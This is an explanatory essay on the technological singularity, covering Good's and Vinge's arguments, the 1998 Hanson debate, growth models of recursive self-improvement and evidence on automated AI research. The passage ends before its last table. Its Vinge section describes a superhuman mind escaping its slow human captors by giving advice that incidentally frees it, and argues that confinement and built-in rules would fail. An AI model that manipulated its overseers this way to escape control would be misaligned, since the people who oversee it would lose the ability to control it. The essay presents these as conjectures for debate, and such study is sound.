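# Would a technological singularity make conflict between humans and machines moot, and what could anyone predict about it?

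## What Good and Vinge meant by the singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which minds more intelligent than any human drive technical progress, and the models people use to make sense of human affairs stop working. Most writers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to supply those minds. People often conclude from this that nobody can foresee anything about the world beyond that point, and that a struggle between humans and machines would by then be moot. Whether either conclusion follows depends a good deal on what the hypothesis claims. The two people who did most to shape it, the British statistician I. J. Good and the American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, made slightly different claims.

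### Von Neumann's remark and Good's argument

The word goes back to John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped design some of the early electronic computers. In a tribute written after von Neumann's death, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) paraphrased one of their conversations, about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in the way people live. These seemed to be nearing an "essential singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Vinge (1993) quotes the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

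In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly. An essential singularity is an especially wild kind, where the function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value in any region around the point, however small. It is unclear whether von Neumann meant "essential" this strictly, since Ulam was paraphrasing him. The remark describes ordinary progress getting faster until an old way of life ends, and doesn't mention a mind greater than a human one.

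Good first described a mechanism for the singularity in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), a report on perceptrons (an early kind of learning machine) and similar devices. He wrote that once a machine is good enough, people can have it design a better one, and an "explosion" will then clearly occur. Machines would take over the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. Good thought this could end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He added that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings.

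He returned to the idea in a paper of 1965, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", from which Vinge quotes the central passage. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. (The usual word today is superintelligence.) His argument then takes three steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine outdoes every human at every intellectual activity.
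2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine could design even better machines, an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

The first two steps are nearly true by definition, but the third doesn't follow from them alone. A machine that designs better than its makers can presumably improve itself, since it is one of the things they designed. Runaway improvement also requires that the gains not shrink too quickly from one round to the next, a condition that later writers have expressed in equations.

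Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. This condition is odd because people would already need enough control over the machine to get an honest answer from it. In 1959 Good had made the designers responsible for choosing the machine's aims. He doesn't treat the intelligence explosion itself as settling whether people stay in charge in either text. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, but no one did.

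### Vinge's version

Vinge (1944–2024) published science fiction from 1965 and, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, was a professor of mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists an opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* as his first piece on the singularity in print. In its key passage, which Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* reproduces, Vinge wrote that when intelligences greater than our own are created, history will reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole, and the world will pass far beyond our understanding. He added that this transition prevented writers like himself from extrapolating realistically to an interstellar future.

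Vinge made the fuller statement ten years later, at a symposium that NASA hosted on 30 and 31 March 1993. According to NASA's *Vision 21*, the meeting was about the science and technology that space exploration would require over the next thousand years, and Vinge was one of four keynote speakers. In his essay for the symposium, Vinge predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence was created before 2005 or after 2030.

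He named four routes:

- Developers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- The links between people and computers become so close that one may reasonably regard the users as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

The first three depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his dates mostly on the steady growth of computing power. The third and fourth matter for any question about conflict between humans and machines, because on those routes the superhuman side would consist at least partly of people. Vinge called work on networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification" and thought it was very likely a much easier route than pure AI. He had hoped it would also be safer, but by the end of the essay he no longer thought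 he could say so. An informal reviewer had pointed out that amplifying individuals creates a rather sinister elite, and Vinge himself suspected that a creature built from scratch might be more benign than one that evolved through millions of years of deadly competition. A conflict that arose this way would be between enhanced people and everyone else.

Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence. *Weak superhumanity* is a mind of human quality that runs faster. He asked the reader to imagine being held prisoner in a house, with only a thin data link to captors who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, one hour for the captors is about 114 years for the prisoner. Vinge had little doubt that over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. *Strong superhumanity* is a mind of higher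 quality than a human's. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of dog life, would produce any human insight. He complained that most speculation about superintelligence assumes the weak form, and he thought the strong form was a better guide to the world after the singularity.

Vinge's prisoner has a human mind, so his captors could understand perfectly well that he wants to get out and still lose him. If Vinge is right about the prisoner, weak superhumanity is enough for people to lose control. His claim that people could not even understand what follows depends much more on strong superhumanity.

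Vinge considered superhuman intelligence, not fast progress, the essence of the singularity. He made this point while discussing von Neumann, who he thought still had normal progress in mind. Without greater minds, Vinge expected a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb. He borrowed this picture from Gunther Stent, a molecular biologist who had predicted in 1969 that progress would end in a golden age. In that future, hardware performance levels off because people cannot automate the increasingly complex work of designing the next generation. Stent himself had said that the development of transhuman intelligence would invalidate his forecast.

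The argument rests on how fast different minds can solve problems. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, which tests changes in the real world. Humans can run "what if" simulations in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that run such simulations faster still should outpace humans in a similar way, and part of their progress would be creating even more intelligent minds. A period of rapid invention would therefore not count as a singularity unless greater intelligence was driving it.

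Vinge disagreed with Good about control. He wrote that Good had captured the runaway in machine intelligence but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences, since such a machine would not be humankind's tool any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He used the example of a prisoner to argue that physical confinement would fail. He also argued against relying on rules built into the machine's mind, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it clearly less able than a machine without them, and human rivalry would then favour the dangerous models. He thought competition would defeat bans too, since they merely ensure that someone else gets the technology first.

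Both arguments are conjectures, and the one about rules assumes that safety rules would make machines much less capable, which Vinge asserted but did not measure. He still thought human choices could make a difference. He wrote that people, as the initiators, are free to set initial conditions that lead to less hostile outcomes, though it may be unclear which nudge is the right one. He listed physical human extinction among the bad outcomes and suspected that it might not be the scariest.

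### One word for several claims

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of the singularity. His *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* explains that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that they rarely stayed on one topic long enough to test the idea. Thirteen people commented, and Vinge answered them. From 6 to 20 September, anyone could join a debate on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped to use technology to outgrow human limits. The commentators included the science-fiction writers Gregory Benford and David Brin, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Max More, and the physicist Michael Nielsen. Good and Stent were also invited, but neither is among the people to whom Vinge replied.

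Bostrom complained that different authors used the word for different things, and that sometimes the same author did. He separated three claims:

- *Verticality*: technological change becomes extremely fast.
- *Superintelligence*: minds far beyond the best human ones come into existence.
- *Unpredictability*: past a certain point people can know next to nothing about what happens.

One of these claims could be true without the others. Some invention other than a greater mind might bring a burst of very rapid change, and superhuman minds might emerge slowly, over decades of enhancement. Bostrom asked whether, if the first two claims came true but the third, unpredictability, failed, we should say that there was no singularity or that there was one and Vinge had been wrong about its nature. He called the question purely verbal but wanted an answer so that people would not misunderstand one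 another. He doubted the third claim even if the other two held. It is a very strong claim because it denies that anyone can know what would follow, and anyone who fully believed it would have no reason to try to steer events towards a good outcome.

In his replies, Vinge largely accepted this classification. He wrote that his notion was that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of progress, and that its existence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past ones. He considered verticality just a plausible side effect. He had never meant that anything becomes infinite, and he conceded that the name's false suggestion of this was probably its greatest weakness.

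The second point is much milder than Vinge's black hole comparison of 1983. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". That reading was slightly generous, because Vinge said that his intuition still favoured the strong version, though he admitted that he had no conclusive argument for it and found a more level-headed view of superhuman minds increasingly plausible.

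Speed also stopped being part of the definition. In the mailing-list posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge divides the possible futures into no singularity, a "hard takeoff" (a sudden transition) and a "soft takeoff" (a gradual one). He would have bet on a very hard takeoff. His second choice was no singularity, because people would never learn to manage the complexity of software. Hanson replied with exasperation that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge's dramatic opinions about timing and speed were no part of the concept. This is a fair complaint about the debate, and it means that someone can accept Vinge's singularity while rejecting both the overnight transformation and the unpredictable future that people associate with it.

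Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who also took part, had divided the subject differently, and the Australian writer Damien Broderick passed Sandberg's scheme on to the discussion. In the *transcension*, people become more than human, by augmentation or by uploading their minds, and what they become is unknowable. The *inflexion point* is where growth on an S-shaped curve of progress begins to slow. The *prediction horizon*, or wall, is the date after which people can no longer predict or understand much of what is going on.

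The inflexion point is nearly the reverse of Good's explosion, because change is fastest there and then slows. Vinge said he had wanted the word "singularity" partly to convey the prediction horizon. He explained the horizon by analogy with physics and mathematics, as a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed. On this reading, the horizon depends on the model, and someone with a better model might predict further ahead.

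After 1998, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, distinguished three schools, which LessWrong lists as accelerating change (the inventor Ray Kurzweil), the event horizon (Vinge) and the intelligence explosion (Good). In an essay on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2007), Yudkowsky observed that the schools' core claims support one another but their strong claims tend to conflict. For example, a forecaster who predicts the technology of 2099 from a smooth exponential curve cannot also hold that nothing beyond superintelligence is foreseeable. The word "singularity" has become less common, partly because of this history. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, notes that researchers on AI alignment (the problem of giving AI systems the aims their makers intend) no longer use it much.

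### Two senses of "moot"

"Moot" is also ambiguous. Someone who says that a singularity would make conflict between humans and machines moot may mean that the conflict would not arise, or that it would arise but its result would already be certain. Two farmers who share a well stop having a reason to quarrel over it once piped water reaches them both. A farmer whose valley the government means to flood for a reservoir still has a quarrel that matters, even though he is going to lose it.

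A singularity could make conflict moot either because no conflict would arise or because the result would be certain. The first claim requires a premise about what the machines want and what they need to get it, which doesn't follow from great intelligence or fast progress. The second requires a premise about relative power and about when one side's advantage becomes permanent. That might happen well before any open contest, for instance when designers choose a machine's aims, as Good wanted them to do in 1959. Strong unpredictability supports neither claim, because a person who holds that nothing can be known about the world after the singularity cannot also know that humans and machines will have no quarrel in it, or which of them would win.

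A *clash of interests* is also different from a *fight*. Two parties have a clash of interests when they want things they cannot both have. They fight when at least one of them uses force or sabotage to get its way. The farmer in the valley may sell up, go to court or reach for a shotgun, but the clash is the same. Vinge's prisoner and his captors want incompatible things from the first day, yet he gets out by giving advice, without anyone using force. Humans and rabbits have a clash of interests every time someone ploughs a field with a warren in it, though humans do not wage war on rabbits.

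A world without fighting may be one in which the parties' interests agree or they have struck a bargain. It may also be one in which the weaker side has seen that resistance is useless, or has not noticed what it is losing. In the last two cases there is little to see because the result is certain, and an observer could easily think no conflict had arisen when one side had already lost.

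## How an intelligence explosion would run, and how fast

A machine able to design better machines might set off an intelligence explosion, depending on how much each round of design improves the machines and how long each round takes. I. J. Good thought it "unquestionably" would.

In a typical round of development at an AI company today, researchers use the current model to help them think of changes that might make the next one more capable or cheaper to train. They write the code, test the changes on a small scale and drop most of them. The rest go into a large training run, which can last for months. Engineers then test the new model, correct some of its faults and hand it to the researchers, who use it to look for the next changes. If it helps them more than the old model did, the next round should bring a bigger improvement or finish sooner. This is called recursive self-improvement,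 whether AI does a small part of the work or all of it.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that other loops could run alongside this one, with AI systems designing better chips or rewriting the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools. The loops differ in length. Ord estimates that developing a successor to the lithography machines that print today's finest chips would take decades, a better method of pretraining (the first and largest stage of a model's training) months, and a change to the surrounding software seconds.

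*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reduces the self-improvement loop to three quantities. The gain is how much a more capable system raises the productivity of later research, after losses. The delay is how long that help takes to arrive. The hardness is how much harder further improvements get as capability rises. Delay matters as much as gain, since a large gain that takes two years to arrive can produce slower progress than a small one that arrives every week.

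### From steady growth to a vertical line

Many mathematical models of the loop use a single equation, in which A stands for the capability of the AI system and t for time:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and the constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent r determines how much extra capability speeds up further improvement. If r is 1, doubling capability doubles the speed, and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, doubling capability less than doubles the speed, and growth is slower than exponential. If r is above 1, doubling capability more than doubles the speed, and A goes to infinity at a finite date, which appears on the curve as a vertical asymptote.

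The table gives A for three values of r, with k = 0.5 a year and A = 1 at the start.

| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.89 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 1.75 | 2.07 | 2.40 | 8 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | asymptote |

When r = 2, the solution is A = 1/(1 − 0.5t). Capability doubles in the first year, again in the next six months, and again in the three months after that. The denominator reaches zero at year 2, so the asymptote is there. When r = 1, every doubling takes nearly 17 months.

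The date of the asymptote depends heavily on r. With the same k and the same starting point, the asymptote is 2/(r − 1) years away, which is 20 years if r = 1.1 and 200 years if r = 1.01.

Raising A to a power is convenient, but nothing guarantees that real progress follows that form. Ord therefore lets the speed be any function f(A) and works out a test for an asymptote:

1. Since f(A) is the speed, raising capability by a tiny amount dA takes a time of dA/f(A).
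2. The time needed to climb from the starting level to infinity is the sum of all these tiny times, which is the integral of 1/f(A).
3. If the integral converges to a finite number, A has an asymptote at that time. If the integral grows without limit, there is no asymptote.

The speed must also stay above zero at every level, or progress would stall. In the example with r = 2, the integral of 1/(0.5A²) from 1 to infinity is 2, which agrees with the table. For exponential growth, the integral grows without limit, so an exponential curve never becomes vertical.

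The test shows a kind of growth that the simple equation does not cover. If f(A) = A log A, capability grows faster than any exponential, because the growth rate itself keeps rising. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which increases very slowly but without limit, so there is no asymptote. Suppose that A starts at 2 and grows at a speed of 0.5 A log A per year. After two years it is about 6.6, and after ten it is about 5 × 10^44, while an exponential with the same k would have reached about 300. A is still finite at that point, and it remains finite at every later date.

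Ord thinks growth like this could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as the total grew, because they could use one another's results. Ray Kurzweil preferred the same form because he could not see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge.

An accelerating growth rate does not prove that a curve is heading for an asymptote. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Anyone who assumed the simple equation would conclude that r was above 1 and that the measure would become infinite by a particular date. If the pattern continued, though, the measure would keep growing faster without ever becoming infinite.

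### Generation time

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, but real AI systems arrive one after another, and a new system cannot help with research until it is built. Ord calls the time for one cycle of improvement the generation time, and argues that it determines whether an asymptote is possible.

Suppose each generation of AI takes six months to build and is twice as capable as the one before. Capability then goes from 1 to 4 in a year, to 16 in two years and to 1,024 in five. This growth is exponential, and tripling capability each time would only make it steeper. If the factor kept rising, from doubling to tripling to quadrupling, growth would be faster than exponential. There would still be no vertical asymptote, a date at which capability becomes infinite, because only a finite number of generations fit in before any given date and each one adds a finite amount.

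Now suppose that each generation takes half as long as the one before. The times are 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on, and their sum approaches but never exceeds 12 months. The tenth generation takes less than nine hours and the twentieth about 30 seconds. Infinitely many generations fit into the first year, so A has an asymptote at month 12. This would be true even if each generation added only 1 to A instead of doubling it.

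Ord proves that this stepwise model has an asymptote if and only if the generation times shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total and the improvements do not. For example, if each generation took 6 months divided by its number (6, 3, 2, 1.5 and so on), the times would approach zero, but their sum would grow without limit. Some 12,000 generations would fit into the first five years, yet there would be no asymptote, however large the improvements were.

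In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a loop in which each generation takes less time than the last. Computing speeds were doubling about every two years. If AI systems took over the work of doubling them, and ran on the faster computers they produced, the first doubling would take two years, the second one year and the third six months, and computing speed would become infinite after four years. Ord finds the model instructive but impractical, because keeping up the doubling has required ever more labour and money, and a factory cannot start making a new kind of chip overnight.

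More generally, he thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops do take only seconds, but they change a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, and the gains from them would soon run out if the rest stayed the same. If the generation time has a floor, and each turn multiplies capability by about the same factor, Ord expects a course like this:

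1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its floor, and growth is exponential again but much quicker than before.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

An intelligence explosion might stop before it reaches the limit of intelligence itself because silicon chips or neural networks can only get so good, because the data needed to teach some skill does not exist, or because the AI that started the process had a flaw that its successors could not get past. Different explosions could therefore end at different levels, and the resulting AI would not necessarily be all-knowing.

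Progress could be fast even without an asymptote. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else about the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. People would have a tenth of the usual time to notice a problem and deal with it.

### A vertical asymptote is not a prediction horizon

The curve with r = 2 goes to infinity, but it is still predictable. Someone who knows k, r and the starting value can calculate A for any date before year 2, as well as the date at which the formula must fail. At year 3 the formula gives a capability of −2, which is meaningless. Something that the model leaves out would have to change the growth before year 2, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real capability to become infinite.

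A mathematical singularity is a feature of a curve and a prediction horizon is a limit on what people know, so either can exist without the other. For example, in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues modeled world population growth with a hyperbolic curve, which gave a precise but wrong prediction that the population would reach infinity in 2026. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad cites the case as a warning about extending a trend too far, since population growth slowed and the United Nations projected in 2019 that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

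An asymptote can come from the choice of measure, so it may not describe anything dramatic. An AI system that gets 90% of its tasks right makes a mistake about once in every 10 tasks. At 99% it makes one in every 100, and at 100% it makes none, so the average number of tasks between mistakes is infinite. Yet accuracy has only risen from 90% to 100%, and the system may still be hopeless at other tasks. Ord warns that the popular practice of measuring AI by the length of the tasks it can complete has a similar weakness.

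If a measure of capability has a vertical asymptote at some date, its logarithm has one at the same date. Researchers who disagree about which of the two to use can therefore still agree on whether progress is heading for a singularity, though they may not agree on whether it is exponential.

### Do improvements get harder to find?

Hanson raised the oldest objection to the idea of an intelligence explosion in his 1998 comment on Vinge. He wrote that people who imagine such an explosion picture an engineer making itself 1% smarter, and assume that each further 1% is equally hard. But people tend to make the easiest improvements first. Computers had been making engineers more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, because chip design had become harder at the same time.

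Thorstad has since supported the objection with figures. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the slow, shallow-swimming fish get caught first. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. In semiconductors, research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law held only because companies added far more people and money. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same trouble, because easy discoveries become scarce no matter who is doing the research.

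Defenders of the explosion can accept all of this, and many do. The usual model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who studied how fast human researchers produce new ideas. It has two parameters that slow growth. The first, β, is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The second, λ, is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. When λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output. With a fixed number of researchers, these effects keep growth slower than exponential.

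But when AI does the research, better AI also means more researchers. If a program becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many digital workers. Ord shows that adding this to Jones's model, with the number of chips held constant, gives the equation dA/dt = kA^r again, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth can therefore be explosive even though ideas get harder to find, as long as λ is larger than β. If λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, r is 1.25 and the curve has an asymptote (before allowing for generation time). If β is 1 instead, r is 0.75, and capability keeps rising but more slowly than an exponential.

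This is the main point of disagreement, and history gives only limited evidence about it. In Thorstad's examples the workforce came from outside the process, so better drugs did not produce more chemists. His figures are good evidence that β is large, but they don't show whether a workforce that grows with its own output would grow fast enough to overcome it. The model also has a limitation. It measures efficiency, and Ord admits that it describes an explosion of labour more than one of intelligence, whereas some ideas might never occur to even a million copies of a mediocre researcher.

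Thorstad also disputes philosophers' arguments for an intelligence explosion. David Chalmers claimed that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example was Alan Turing, who could design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the very start of computing, when improvements were easiest to find. Nick Bostrom argued that intelligence would grow at a rate equal to the design effort divided by the difficulty of improvement, and gave reasons to expect that difficulty to stay low. Thorstad finds several of these reasons plausible, such as the possibility of letting a system read a much larger library, but thinks they show only that some quick gains are available.

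Ord's work supports and extends the complaint about Turing. Whether a curve has an asymptote depends on f(A) over the whole range of A, so measurements over a limited stretch can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without assuming the shape of the rest. Ord still counts strong or weak returns as evidence, and he also recommends watching how the returns change and how far the generation time could fall.

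Another of Thorstad's arguments is weaker. He reports that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, and infers that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. But progress in chess and Go was measured by Elo rating, which Ord points out is the logarithm of a player's strength. A steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Progress in the two games is therefore linear or exponential depending on the scale, though this doesn't refute the results on proteins and weather.

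Thorstad argues against a specific scenario, in which sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth ends with machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He makes a good case that nobody has shown this to be likely. Vinge's singularity requires much less, since he dropped speed from the definition and minds somewhat better than the best human ones would be enough.

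### Experiments and computing power

Even if ideas stayed plentiful, some steps in the loop might not speed up. If nine-tenths of a job takes no time and the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the whole job goes only ten times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Thorstad applies it to self-improvement, where companies would need to mine materials, build factories and generate power, and one slow stage would hold up the rest.

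In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk, who works on machine learning at the drug company Pfizer, makes a similar argument about experiments. Luuk simulated researchers who choose hypotheses from a pool and test them one at a time. More intelligent researchers choose better, but each test takes the same time for everyone. Suppose one hypothesis in ten is good. A perfect chooser picks a good one every time. A researcher who spots the best hypothesis one time in ten and otherwise guesses picks a good one 19% of the time, so the perfect chooser finds good hypotheses only about five times as fast. The advantage grows as good hypotheses become rarer, but in this example it can never exceed tenfold.

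In the simulations, even a researcher that always chose perfectly took 902 units of time to finish when tests were slow and physical, compared with 9.4 when they were quick and digital. Required permissions slowed the intelligent researchers most, because they had little wasted effort left to cut.

This result depends largely on Luuk's assumptions. He assumes that researchers cannot invent a cheaper test, run a thousand tests in parallel or replace one with a calculation, but Vinge's whole case for superhuman speed was that better minds would do more of their testing in simulation. Luuk acknowledges that the limit is looser for purely digital work, and improving an AI program is mostly digital work. His argument therefore applies much better to an AI developing a new drug or weapon than to one writing a better version of itself.

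For software, computing power is more likely to be the bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists where a company could run short of chips, which it needs to run its AI researchers, their experiments and the final training run. If ideas are of little use without experiments, more ideas won't help once all the chips for experiments are in use. People could also be a bottleneck, for example if AI systems can do most of the research but can't judge which problems are worth working on. Some economists worry about a shortage of good data, while others think that most progress in algorithms has consisted of learning more from the same data.

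If a lack of chips limits progress, more capable AI can earn money to buy more of them. That feedback loop depends on factories and power stations, so it would be slower than one that only involved software.

### Evidence on whether the loop is running

Until recently, sceptics could say that no AI system had shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement. El Louadi made this point in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025). He wrote that experiments had brought modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and that people had come up with every major new design. He added that yearly spending on AI research had risen from 52 billion dollars in 2020 to a projected 250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, had dropped from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6. This is a poor comparison, because scores cannot exceed 100% and the gains had to shrink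 as scores approached that limit.

His main claim was about fully autonomous improvement, and the newer evidence is mostly about partial automation. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *When AI builds itself*, a long account of how much AI contributes to its own development. It includes results from CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's findings using the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had essentially mastered the test fifteen months later. Researchers need to be able to reproduce results, but doing so is much easier than knowing what to study. Anthropic says that public tests cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development.

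Anthropic's internal figures got more attention. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* both report Claude's share of the company's code. Neither figure measures how much faster the research goes. As Claude produced more code, the staff who reviewed it became the bottleneck, which The Next Web describes as a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

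According to The Decoder, Anthropic describes three possible futures. Progress might stall, which the company thinks is unlikely because it hasn't seen progress level off yet. People might keep setting the direction while a firm of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more. Anthropic believes it is on this path. Or AI systems might take over the whole process of building their successors.

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to work out how close the loop is to sustaining itself, meaning whether the percentage growth rate would keep rising if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. In their model, better algorithms affect further discoveries in two ways. The direct effect, which Hanson and Thorstad worry about, is that past discoveries make the next ones harder or easier to find. The indirect effect is that better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and those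 systems then help find new algorithms.

The economists measure each route by an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if the two routes' elasticities add up to more than 1. For instance, if a 1% improvement in algorithms directly raised the speed of discovery by 0.4%, the route through AI would have to contribute more than 0.6%. The total corresponds to Ord's r, and a total above 1 leads to an asymptote only under the further conditions he describes. The economists add that elasticities can change, so a self-sustaining acceleration might eventually fade.

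To apply this to real systems, Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines a model's results on many tests. They estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since companies launched coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs on their own), the gain has been around 9% per point. Over ten points, that makes research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with four times at 15%. By this estimate, AI progress is speeding up AI research, but not enough for the acceleration to sustain itself, although they also find that the gain per point has been increasing.

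They call the calculation back-of-the-envelope, and the 9% comes from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, has studied how difficult it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys of this kind. It cites that research in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a review of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. An error of a few percentage points would put the loop much nearer the threshold or much further from it.

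METR also faulted Anthropic for overlooking that AI research could speed up substantially before it was fully automated. The model of Cunningham and colleagues supports this point, since their condition can be met while people still do some of the research. In the same model, the growth rate could fall even if AI did all the research, provided the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough.

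The loop might also improve some abilities and not others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making a training program run faster, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Systems could improve rapidly at the first without getting much better at the second. Ord has a similar worry about skills where answers are hard to score, because much recent progress has come from training on problems with checkable solutions. An explosion confined to checkable problems would produce AI systems far beyond people in mathematics and programming but perhaps no better at judging a business plan.

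Outsiders can check very little of this. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that existing tests are not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that the rest of the evidence is almost entirely what companies choose to release. It warns that an extreme explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. Cunningham and colleagues list figures that companies could safely publish, including how fast their algorithms improve and what share of technical advances AI produces. Ord would add the generation time to that list.

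### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path in which AI first helps with programming, then takes over parts of the research and finally runs whole projects. One professor expected companies to remove people from the loop "by all means" once they became the main bottleneck.

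Beyond that point the predictions diverged. Researchers at the leading companies took explosive growth more seriously than academics did. This difference is hard to interpret, because company researchers see the newest systems first but also have more reason to believe in them. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, finding some through their publications on self-improvement and others through personal recommendations, so the 25 they interviewed do not represent the field. The interviews also took place before most of the 2026 measurements.

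One company researcher defended the word "singularity", which colleagues sometimes mock. The researcher compared it to an event horizon, because they could not picture what it would be like to have built something that improved itself so quickly. This is a prediction horizon in Vinge's sense, caused by the speed of improvement. A generation time of a few weeks might be enough to produce it, even if the growth curve has no asymptote.

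## Whether the course of rapid change can be forecast

Rapid change could make the future unpredictable in two ways. People might be unable to predict where the world as a whole is heading, or what one mind smarter than their own will do next. Only the first is a prediction horizon, and there is some evidence about it because people have been making forecasts about AI with specific dates for about sixty years.

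### A wall or a fog

In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". Even empires within the solar system now seemed to them part of a post-human age.

Hanson replied in 1998 that he saw no sharp horizon. "Our vision just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual," he wrote, though he granted that new kinds of mind might make the future somewhat harder to foresee. He also noted that Vinge had used present-day ideas about minds to work out how strange the future might be, which suggests that those ideas would still be of some use after a singularity.

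Michael Nielsen made the disagreement easier to test by defining a future as predictable to the extent that people can give some outcomes higher probabilities than others. In 1996, for example, nobody knew for certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence strongly favoured him. On this definition, a wall is a date after which nobody has any reason to favour one outcome over another, while in a fog the probabilities even out gradually, and faster for some questions than for others.

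In a message that Hanson forwarded to the Extropians list, Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would see the singularity as more of a horizon. He kept the stronger word because the human mind's natural flexibility had been enough for earlier technological horizons, and he expected this change to be more like the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. On this view, the singularity is a wall to prediction for people who stay as they are.

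### Why speed shortens foresight

A quantity that doubles every 7 months grows about 11-fold in 24 months. If it doubles every 4 months, it grows 64-fold, so a forecaster who mistakes one rate for the other will be wrong by a factor of about six.

Both rates are close to real estimates. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's figures for early 2026, cites METR's earlier estimate of a 7-month doubling time and calculates that the horizon had since been growing about tenfold a year, or doubling roughly every three and a half months.

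Small errors also matter more when growth is fast. The table shows what happens if the true doubling time is 10% shorter than the forecaster thinks.

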